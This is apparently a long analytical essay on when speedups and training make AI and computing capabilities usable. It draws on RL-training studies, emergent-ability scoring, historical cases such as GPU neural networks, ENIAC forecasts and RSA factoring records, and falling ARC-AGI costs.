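| 5 | about 1,200 | 17 |
| 10 | about 510,000 | 105 |
| 20 | about 86 billion | about 3,800 |

For five steps, training is equivalent to a 70-fold speedup, and many laboratories could have paid for 1,200 attempts instead. For 20 steps, the equivalent speedup is about 23 million-fold, and no laboratory would pay for 86 billion attempts. The same improvement in step accuracy therefore saves a modest amount of sampling on short chains, but more attempts can't practically replace it on long ones.

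More compute could substitute for training if a verifier could check every step. The weaker model could then repeat each step until it was right before going on to the next. With up to 17 attempts at each of 20 steps, or 340 attempts at most, it would complete the chain with 95% probability. The compute needed to do without training therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise partial progress.

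### A trillion-weight model

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights by reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions, and tracked both first-attempt accuracy and pass@1024. Both rose early in training, then pass@1024 levelled off while first-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The researchers call the early phase discovery and the later one sharpening.

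Sharpening reduces the compute needed for sampling, since the model solves much the same problems with fewer attempts. The early rise is different, because the original model didn't achieve the same result even with 1,024 attempts. New ways of reasoning may not account for all of that rise, however, because the researchers raised the maximum answer length from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during training. Longer answers contain more sequential reasoning, which many short attempts can't always replace, as Mirtaheri and colleagues showed with the two-path puzzle. A count of attempts also doesn't reflect the extra compute that longer answers use.

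Tang and colleagues describe the patterns that reinforcement learning discovers as already dormant in the original model, and what a model learned in its initial training as "a rigid upper bound". Their result is compatible with the weak form of the more-compute reply, but it counts against the strong form for anyone limited to 1,024 attempts.

### Better sampling without training

Sampling methods can also narrow the gap between an original model and a trained one without any verifier. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from the original model but favour whole answers to which it assigns a high probability. Suppose an answer can begin with either of two words. The first word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. Choosing word by word gives the second word a 60% chance. Squaring the probabilities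 of the complete answers gives 0.16 for the single answer and 0.04 for each of the other three, so the first word's chance rises to 57% (0.16 out of a total of 0.28).

A computer can't list every possible answer to a real question, so the method uses an approximation. It drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in the draft and rewrites everything after that point. If the model assigns the new version a higher probability, the method usually keeps it. Otherwise, it usually keeps the old one. It repeats this process ten times for each additional block of 192 tokens, raising probabilities to the fourth power instead of squaring them. The table gives the percentage of problems that the mathematical Qwen2.5 model answered correctly when it gave one final answer to each.

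| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Original model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Original model, rewriting method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The original model comes close to the trained one on these tests, and does better on programming. Karan and Du estimate that the rewriting method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, and many users could run that much extra computation. These results are strong evidence for the more-compute reply on problems of this difficulty, because users don't need to recognise the right answer themselves.

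Much of the improvement needed no extra compute. Low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose likelier tokens more often, closed 19.4 points of the 28.9-percentage-point gap between the original and trained models on MATH500. The rewriting method closed another 5.8. Comparing the trained model only with ordinary sampling would have greatly overestimated what training added. The rewriting also happens in sequence, so unlike separate attempts, it makes the user wait longer no matter how many machines are available.

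### When the yardstick makes the jump

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these sudden gains come from how researchers score the answers, which would make them weaker examples of the feasibility argument than they seem.

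Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the answer is correct with probability q^10.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3,066 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 494 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 105 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 27 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 7 |
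| 99% | 90.4% | 2 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that as GPT-3 models get larger, the share of arithmetic problems they answer completely correctly stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that more than 92% of reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a suitably strict score.

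Small tests make the jump in capability look sharper. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and gets one attempt at each of 100 questions, it scores zero about 90% of the time. Its success rate could rise tenfold with little change in its score.

Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoided this problem by sampling until the model succeeded. A model that needs about 10,000 attempts per success has a success rate of about 0.0001, which an ordinary test would record as zero. By measuring such small rates, the researchers could see small models improving long before they passed any ordinary test. They used the trend to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion weights would write programs, and came within 0.05% of the result before they had trained it. On one task, however, improvement accelerated with model size in a way that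 the usual formula couldn't fit, so better measurement doesn't explain every abrupt change.

A smooth score is useful for forecasting, but users often care instead about whether the whole task succeeds. A ship can't sail safely with one of its ten containers loose, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of a usable capability, and a jump in it is a real change for the user even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

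The timing of that change depends on whether the user can check answers. To be right 95% of the time on the ten-token task, a user without a verifier needs a model that gets about 99.5% of tokens right. With a reliable verifier and 105 attempts, 70% is enough. Between those two accuracies, the same model is usable for the task only with the verifier.

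## Case histories: neural networks, weather forecasts and factoring

Historical records show whether the speedup came before the new result and what people thought possible beforehand. They may also show that somebody had already paid for the result before the speedup made it cheaper, as the strong form of the more-compute reply implies. Unlike an experiment that runs a slow program beside a fast one, they can't show what would have happened without the speedup, because data, methods and budgets usually changed in the same years.

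Case histories are also a biased sample. People write about speedups that came just before a breakthrough and forget the ones that changed nothing. If a hundred fields each got a tenfold speedup and only three produced something new, most of the histories would be about those three. Case histories can therefore show that a speedup sometimes makes a capability usable, but not how often it does.

### Neural networks on graphics cards

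In 2009 most researchers still trained neural networks on ordinary processors. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) argued that slow training was keeping the networks small. They worked on deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data. Four recent networks from other researchers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and Raina and colleagues wanted to train networks with 100 million. They warned that the comparison was rough because the other researchers may not have used the largest networks they could.

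Training a four-layer network with 100 million weights took several weeks on a dual-core CPU and about a day on a GPU. For a single layer with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. At those rates, ten million examples would take less than five hours on the GPU and more than ten days on the CPU. The GPU was 12 to 72 times faster, with the greatest speedup for the largest layers. It was about 10 times faster for a different design, in which each unit receives input from only a patch of the image.

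Adding processors would not have been an easy substitute. Each adjustment to the weights depends on the one before, so the work is hard to divide among separate machines. On the other hand, a researcher who expects a good result can tolerate a wait of several weeks. Raina and colleagues hoped that larger networks would perform better, but their experiments measured only speed, so they had made the computation practical without yet knowing whether its result would be useful.

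Plain neural networks with many layers had seemed to work no better than shallow ones, and researchers had moved on to more complicated methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used a GPU to find out whether the deep networks really failed or "just need more training time". They tested them on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. To keep the networks from memorising the images, they slightly distorted every training image before each pass.

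Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. It trained for 114.5 hours on a computer with one graphics card, which made the training calculations 40 times faster. Without the card, the run would have taken slightly less than 114.5 × 40 = 4,580 hours (about 191 days), because the card sped up the distortion of the images only tenfold. The table applies the same multiplication to their other results.

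| Weights (millions) | Error rate | Time with the graphics card | Estimated time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | below 1% | under 2 hours | about 3 days |
| 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 hours | 39 days |
| 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 hours | 74 days |
| 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 hours | 111 days |
| 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 hours | 191 days |

Few researchers would tie up a computer for six months to test an unpopular idea, and comparing several designs would have taken years or several computers. This is a good example of a result that was possible in principle but that nobody obtained. The top row weakens the case, though, because a deep plain network could get below 1% error in about three days on the old processor, which was enough to show that such networks did not simply fail. Cireşan and colleagues call training big networks on ordinary processors "next to impossible", but that is true only of the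 record result.

The record was also only four errors better than the previous best of 39, a difference that chance could easily produce. The GPU changed what researchers believed about a cheap, simple method, and so which experiments they thought were worth running next. It didn't make reading digits newly possible, since banks and post offices were already using software to read handwriting.

### A face detector on 16,000 cores

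Google's run on 16,000 processor cores directly tests the reply that one could simply use more compute, because the company paid for scale before a cheaper method was available. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from the internet. Although the images were unlabelled, the network developed a unit that responded to human faces, and others that responded to cats and human bodies. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

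The computation took about 1.15 million core-hours. Cloud companies charged roughly ten cents per core-hour at the time, so it would have cost about $115,000. Many organisations could have paid that, but they would also have needed software to coordinate a thousand machines, which Google had written for itself.

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days, using three machines with four graphics cards each. The weights alone needed about 7 GB of memory and each card had only 4 GB, so the researchers had to split the network among the cards. They also needed faster connections between the machines, because copying a gigabyte of weights over an ordinary computer network took at least eight seconds, while a card could do the calculations for one image in milliseconds.

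The best unit in the new network told faces from other images with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. A university group could now do what had recently required one of the world's largest computing companies. The strong form of the reply is right about this capability, since Google had already paid to develop it, but the speedup made it usable for people with much smaller budgets.

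Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network six times as large, which no one had done before, but the results were slightly worse.

| Accuracy of the best unit (%) | Guessing | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.7 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| Upper bodies | 64.7 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Cats | 64.7 | 73.0 | 69.4 |

Histories tend to leave out outcomes like this. The larger network had become practical to train, but nobody knew how to get better results from it than from a smaller one. Coates and colleagues thought networks of this size might need new algorithms.

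The result that did most to convince the field came from a project with a much smaller budget than Google's. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton (2012) trained a network now known as AlexNet on two graphics cards for five to six days. In a competition to label photographs, the right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They said that the cards' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate had limited the network's size. If ordinary processors were 40 times slower, the same run on two of them would have taken more than six months.

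The training data and methods had changed too. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which was released only in 2009, and used a recent technique called dropout to avoid memorising them. A researcher with Google's machines in 2005 would have had enough computing power but not the photographs. Fast training was useful to AlexNet, and probably necessary on its developers' budget, but we can't tell from this history how much of the improvement came from speed.

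### Forecasts that keep pace with the weather

The neural-network researchers could have chosen to wait longer, but a weather forecaster has a fixed deadline, because a forecast for tomorrow is useless once tomorrow has passed.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather by hand during the First World War. In a 1922 book, he reported that a six-hour forecast for a small part of Europe had taken him about six weeks. He imagined overcoming this delay purely by adding people, with 64,000 calculating together in a hall to keep pace with the weather of the whole globe. But his trial forecast was badly wrong, so doing the same calculation faster would not have made it useful. It predicted that air pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, when the pressure hardly changed.

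By 1950 meteorologists had a simpler set of equations and an electronic computer, the US Army's ENIAC. Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann used it to calculate four 24-hour forecasts for days in early 1949. Peter Lynch, a meteorologist who later repeated the calculations, describes the work in *The ENIAC Forecasts* (2008). The results resembled the real weather closely enough to show that the method worked. But each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, which was too slow for practical use because the predicted weather would have arrived at about the time the forecast was ready.

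Here a twofold speedup would have mattered. Much of the 24 hours went on handling punched cards, and Charney and colleagues thought a better routine could cut the total to 12 hours, which would have left half a day's warning. A second ENIAC, had one existed, would have done little to reduce the delay, because each step of a forecast starts from the results of the previous step. Several machines could have shared the work within a step, but only by constantly exchanging results.

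Regular computer forecasts began in Sweden in 1954 and in the United States in 1955, on faster machines. The early American forecasts were worse than those of experienced human forecasters, so meeting the deadline was not enough to make them useful. Meteorologists spent several more years improving the models.

Once computers could finish a useful forecast before the weather arrived, meteorologists used further gains in speed to add detail. Those gains have been large: in 2008, Peter Lynch and Owen Lynch ran one of the ENIAC forecasts on a Nokia mobile phone in less than a second. ENIAC calculated the weather at points roughly 700 kilometres apart. Halving that distance requires four times as many points on a flat map and time steps half as long, so the work grows eightfold and would have taken ENIAC eight days instead of one. Forecasts have therefore improved gradually with computing power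 since the 1950s.

ENIAC is the clearest case for the feasibility argument. Cutting the calculation from 24 hours to 12 makes a useless forecast useful, and no buyer could have changed the deadline. The case gives less support to the idea that speed alone made forecasting feasible, because Richardson failed partly because of his method, and Charney's simplified equations did as much as the computer to overcome that failure.

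### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring a number that is the product of two large primes. In 1991 the company behind RSA began publishing numbers for people to try to factor. The largest one publicly factored by February 2020 was RSA-250, which has 829 bits, or binary digits. Factoring it with the open-source program CADO-NFS took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to 2,700 processor cores running for a year.

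That record stood for six and a half years. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, announced the factors of the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. Weis, who works at Anthropic, credits Claude with helping but doesn't say how much machine time the factoring took. Anyone can confirm both results by multiplying the factors.

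Early accounts of a breakthrough can get its cause badly wrong. Before Lu explained the method, Scientific American supposed that it involved just trying random primes until one divided RSA-260. About 3 × 10^127 primes have the right number of digits, so no computer could have found a factor that way.

Lu in fact used the number field sieve, the same algorithm as the 2020 team, and a heavily modified version of the same program. A summary of Lu's technical account by kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, describes three main stages:

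1. Choosing a pair of polynomials suited to the number took 643 GPU-days.
2. Sieving, a search for billions of numerical relations that together reveal the factors, took 3,813 GPU-days. It found 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct.
3. Combining the relations took 467 GPU-days. This meant solving a system of equations whose matrix had 656 million rows and 98.4 billion entries other than zero.

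The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000 at market prices, but Lu used spare machines and finished within about two weeks. Lu estimated that sieving cost about a tenth as much as with the best program previously known to the public. Cognition's Devin AI agents helped write and tune the GPU code and organise the runs.

### How much harder is a larger number?

The number field sieve takes more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. For a number n, the standard estimate of its work is

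L(n) = exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

For 829 bits, the expression in brackets comes to 54.84, and for 896 bits to 56.74. The difference is 1.90, so factoring the larger number takes about e^1.90, or 6.7, times as much work. The ratios are rough because the formula ignores lower-order terms, which can matter at these sizes, and does not account for memory. The table uses them to estimate what each factorisation would have required with the 2020 program, at an assumed price of three cents per core-hour.

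| Bits | Work relative to 829 bits | Core-years with the 2020 program | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 1 | 2,700 | $0.7 million |
| 862 | 2.6 | 6,900 | $1.8 million |
| 896 | 6.7 | 18,000 | $4.7 million |
| 1,024 | 200 | 540,000 | $140 million |

Many companies and governments could have paid $5 million in 2020, and most of the work divides easily among machines, so the strong form of the more-compute reply holds for both September records. But nobody had a reason to pay, because the cash prizes had ended in 2007 and the challenge numbers don't protect anything valuable. Lu and Weis had access to idle GPUs, which made the price much less of an obstacle.

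By the same formula, a tenfold speedup raises the size of the largest number that can be factored on a given budget from 829 bits to only about 911. Most RSA keys have had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 bits, so a codebreaker who can already factor 829-bit numbers gains almost nothing from further speedups until they make 1,024-bit numbers feasible, when the gain is large.

That threshold now looks close. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 78 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one, so Lu's program would need about 380,000 GPU-days, worth about $32 million. A company with 10,000 such GPUs could do it in about 38 days if the work divided as well as it did for RSA-260. The last stage might not divide as well, because its matrix would be much larger. Even for RSA-260, storing the positions of the matrix entries at four bytes each would take nearly 400 GB, more than any single GPU holds. In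 Ivezic (2026), *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis is more confident and considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets.

Opinion has moved a long way since April 2020, when a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) put the cost of factoring even a 1,024-bit number at "many millions of dollars" and concluded that secrets of ordinary value were safe. The cost estimate may still be right, but more organisations now own that much computing power and might have some of it standing idle. A rich government could perhaps have paid the 2020 price, and would have had no reason to announce it.

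Weeks later, in November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had also found a cheaper way to factor such keys and another to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure against these attacks. By the formula, factoring one takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit number, so a tenfold speedup makes little difference.

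### The cost of writing the fast program

The factoring records also required programming work, which is usually left out of the feasibility argument. Suitable GPUs had been on sale for years before 2026, and the algorithm dates from around 1990, but someone with scarce expertise still had to rewrite a complicated program for the new hardware. Few experts would spend months on that for a record with no prize. If AI agents cut the work from months to weeks, they made it practical to develop the speedup itself.

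No one tested this by having the same engineers work without agents. Other people were also interested in factoring on GPUs. *cuda-mpqs*, by Heinrichs and Januszewski, describes a program that runs entirely on GPUs and factored a 512-bit challenge number in July 2026. It uses the quadratic sieve, an older algorithm whose work grows faster with the size of the number than that of the number field sieve. By the usual formulas, going from 512 bits to the 862 bits of RSA-260 multiplies the work of the quadratic sieve by about 10 million and that of the number field sieve by about 100,000. Their program would therefore not have reached RSA-260 soon, but its existence makes it likely that somebody would eventually have moved the number field sieve to GPUs as well. The agents probably brought the records forward by an unknown number of months or years.

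### Measuring jumps in years

Two records in 16 days, after six and a half years without one, look like a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, developed a way to check such impressions. It calculates how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to reach the new level. If a record has been rising by one kilometre a year and then rises by 21 kilometres in a year, it is 20 years ahead of its trend. When progress is exponential, the calculation uses percentages. If performance usually doubles every two years, an immediate tenfold improvement equals 6.6 years of progress.

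In 2020, AI Impacts reported ten events that each put some measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. None was an advance in computing. The researchers looked partly where people expected to find jumps, so the numbers don't show how common jumps are in technology generally.

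Thresholds explain some of the ten cases well. Aircraft could fly a little further each year until, in 1919, one could just cross the Atlantic. The fastest crossing then fell from more than four days to about 16 hours, although the range of aircraft had grown gradually. Similarly, engineers had been laying longer and longer telegraph cables before they attempted to cross an ocean. Other cases need a different explanation. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, and the superconductor was a surprising discovery. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, was built mainly because somebody decided to spend the money.

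By this measure, the advances in the computing case histories are modest. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of earlier progress in the same competition, though the group had only two years of results to compare it with.

Whether the 896-bit factoring record of September 2026 came early depends on the trend used for comparison. The public record rose from 512 bits in August 1999 to 829 in February 2020, or about 15 bits a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 930 bits by September 2026, so the new record was slightly behind schedule. But progress had slowed to about six bits a year after December 2009, when the record was 768 bits. At that slower rate, the record would have reached only about 868 bits by September 2026, so 896 bits came almost five years early.

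## Observations of deployed systems: price, delay and memory

The record factoring computations only had to be done once, but a commercial AI model runs millions of times for users with very different budgets. Because its price is public, observers can follow the cost of one ability as it falls below what different users would pay.

### From $4,560 to two cents

The best-documented case comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, a leading language model of 2024, solved only 5%.

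In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, try an early version of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings on the same 100 puzzles. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% for $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% for $4,560 a puzzle, or $456,000 in total. The second setting used about 172 times as much compute but took only about ten times as long (13.8 minutes a puzzle against 1.3), which means that many attempts must have run in parallel.

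Later models reached similar scores at far lower cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) collects costs up to early 2026, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* adds a model from July 2026.

| Model | Date | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
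| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | December 2025 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost of a score near 90% fell about 390-fold in the first year and 228,000-fold in 19 months.

The more-compute reply is right that the ability existed in December 2024. o3 completed the $456,000 run, and that is a small sum for a company like OpenAI. But ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3 in its best run cost some 900 times as much as a person, and no business would have used it to solve such puzzles. ARC Prize's public leaderboard also excluded that run, because its rules capped the cost of a run at $10,000. o3's $2,680 run was within the limit.

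Suppose a buyer would otherwise pay a person $5 a puzzle and requires a score of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 Pro would still have been too expensive after the 390-fold fall in cost, but Opus 4.6 would have been affordable after a further sixfold fall. A buyer who accepted 84.7% could have used Gemini 3 Flash Preview two months earlier. These buyers are hypothetical, since nobody needs ARC puzzles solved for their own sake. The case would be stronger evidence about use if companies had adopted a model for similar work soon after it became cheaper than a person.

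Vahdati and colleagues think the first year's fall in cost came mostly from running fewer attempts in parallel rather than from better algorithms. The arithmetic partly supports them. Going from 1,024 attempts to six cut o3's cost 175-fold, leaving only a 2.2-fold difference in cost between o3's cheaper setting and GPT-5.2 Pro. But o3's score dropped 12 percentage points with fewer attempts, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored three points above o3's best. A model that needs fewer attempts to score well is a better model, so the saving on attempts doesn't account for all of the improvement.

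Each model in the table has different weights, so the fall in cost was also more than a speedup of the same computation. Developers may have trained the later models on more puzzles of this kind, and OpenAI had already trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set. Familiarity with the first set of puzzles probably does not explain the whole fall, because costs also fell on ARC-AGI-2, a harder sequel. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% of those puzzles at $15.72 each, and less than eight months later DeepSeek's model solved 61.4% at $0.04 each.

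Spending more compute on GPT-4 probably could not have matched o3's full score, as ARC Prize argued in 2024, but extra compute did far more for models of that generation than the 5% figure suggests. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write large numbers of candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This solved about 50% of the public puzzles, on which systems usually score higher than on the hidden ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts the cost at around $400 a puzzle. A large ensemble of low-compute competition programs could also reach 81% on a private set, which is most of o3's score.

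### What a price measures

Price is the right measure of whether a user can afford a computation, but a poor measure of how much computation the task takes. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. *BDH-CQ* (2026) compares Luna's cheapest setting with a small model made for ARC puzzles, which costs $0.0007 per puzzle. The price cut reduced the small model's cost advantage from about 57-fold to 11-fold, although both figures use the same test results.

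ARC Prize restated its o3 cost figures twice in 2025, using the price lists of other OpenAI models, because o3 had no official price at the time of the test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that cost $38.99 a puzzle on one set and $19.69 on another, and attributes most of the difference to failed requests to the underlying models. Pricing assumptions and failed requests may therefore explain a twofold gap between two published costs, but they can't explain a 228,000-fold gap.

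*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the cost of a given test score fell among models that offered the best score for their price. It calculated costs for many models by multiplying the number of tokens each used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them, from April 2024 to November 2025.

| Test | Fall in cost per year | 90% confidence interval |
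|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last row rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes values below one, which would mean that costs rose.

To separate efficiency from profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. On the science questions, the cost of reaching a given score with open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 1.4 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of 3.2 for better models and software. The corresponding factor for mathematics is 3.3. This threefold improvement isn't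 a pure speedup, because it includes smaller models trained on better data.

The trend on mathematics was 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open ones. Gundlach and colleagues treat such gaps as a sign of growing competition among sellers. They may be right, but companies with closed models could also have found efficiencies that open developers lacked.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, published in 2025, found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on advanced science questions fell 40-fold a year. That analysis used the price per token, which misses part of the cost of recent reasoning models because they write many more tokens for each answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score was falling about 13-fold a year. In its example,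 the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

A user with a fixed budget doesn't get the newest abilities at these rates, because the best models keep costing more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a record score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On the mathematics test, a model that cost ten cents to run through the questions did about as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier, so a tenfold larger budget bought a lead of about three months. On the science questions, holding cost fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement, so a large part of the apparent progress came from spending more. This pattern fits the strong form of the reply.

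### Answers that must arrive in time

A user who pays a hundred times the price usually can't get an answer a hundred times faster, because a language model writes its tokens one after another. Paying more still helps a little, since some chips are faster than others.

Spoken conversation requires fast replies. Tanya Stivers and colleagues found in 2009 that speakers of ten languages typically begin a reply about a fifth of a second after a question ends. OpenAI's early voice mode for ChatGPT used one model to transcribe the user's speech, GPT-4 to write a reply and a third model to read it aloud, and took 5.4 seconds on average to respond. In May 2024 OpenAI reported an average of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o, which takes in and produces sound directly. GPT-4o was 17 times faster and could also detect tone of voice and laughter, which a transcript leaves out. Some people had used the slower version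 anyway, so its value must have declined gradually with delay.

Robots have stricter limits on delay because objects keep moving while the model calculates. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) turns camera images into movements of a robot arm. The 55-billion-weight version ran on several chips in a data centre and produced one to three movements a second, while a 5-billion-weight version produced about five. Running more copies of the large model wouldn't raise the rate, because each movement depends on what the camera records after the previous one. Helix, released by the robotics company Figure in 2025, divides the job between two models. A 7-billion-weight model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-weight model adjusts the robot's joints 200 times a second. The smaller model was good enough for the fast part, so Figure didn't need to speed up the large one 20-fold.

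Video provides the most precise figures. Most video generators start with random noise and refine all the frames of a clip together over many steps, so the first frame isn't ready until the last one is. In *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, Tianwei Yin and colleagues (2024) started from such a model, which took 219 seconds to make a 128-frame clip on one GPU, or about 0.6 frames a second. They used it to train a faster model, CausVid, which delivers its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then generates 9.4 frames a second.

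CausVid takes four refinement steps where the slow model takes 50, and it generates frames in order, in small groups, using only the frames that came before. The wait for the first frame fell 168-fold, but the frame rate rose only about 16-fold. The remaining factor of about ten came from showing the beginning of the clip before the model had finished generating the rest.

The clips play at 12 frames a second, so CausVid was still slightly too slow for continuous viewing. Starting playback about three seconds late would hide the problem in a ten-second clip, but an endless stream would keep pausing. A further 28% speedup would have removed the pauses. A few months later, Xun Huang and colleagues (2025) passed this threshold in *Self Forcing* with a different video model, whose clips play at 16 frames a second. Their streaming version produced 17 frames a second on one GPU, compared with 0.78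 for the original model.

The streaming models work differently from the slow models they learned from, and steering a video while it plays required that change as well as a speedup. The slow model generates the beginning and end of a video together, so it can adjust an early frame to suit a later one. A studio with many GPUs could have shortened the wait for a finished clip by dividing each of the slow model's steps among them, but viewers still couldn't have changed the story halfway through. CausVid has to continue from the frames it has already shown. Yin and colleagues report that its output is less varied and loses quality in very long videos.

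When people explore a generated world, its frames can't be produced in advance because each one has to reflect what the user has just done. In December 2024 Google DeepMind presented Genie 2, a model that generates such worlds. The examples came from a version too slow to play in real time, while a faster version was playable but looked worse. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It generates 24 frames a second at 720p, which allows about 42 milliseconds per frame, and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. In January 2026 Google opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in the United States, with a limit of 60 seconds per world.

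Google DeepMind also intends these worlds for training AI agents. If a frame takes ten seconds, the program pauses the agent until the frame is ready. A world model that is too slow for a game can therefore already be usable for training agents, much as the early weather forecasts were useful to researchers before they could be used to warn anyone.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

The price trends apply to people who rent access to a model. Anyone running one at home, or in a hospital that is not allowed to send patients' records to an outside company, needs a model that fits in the available machine's memory. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models of any kind by a year or less on several measures, including two knowledge tests, a combined index and a ranking based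 on users' preferences.

The hospital therefore waits up to a year for an ability that it could rent immediately if the rules allowed. Developers train new, smaller models that reach the same scores, sometimes with help from the larger ones, rather than shrinking last year's best model until it fits. A small model can match a large one on a test but store less knowledge that the test doesn't measure, so the lag may be longer for work that the tests don't cover.

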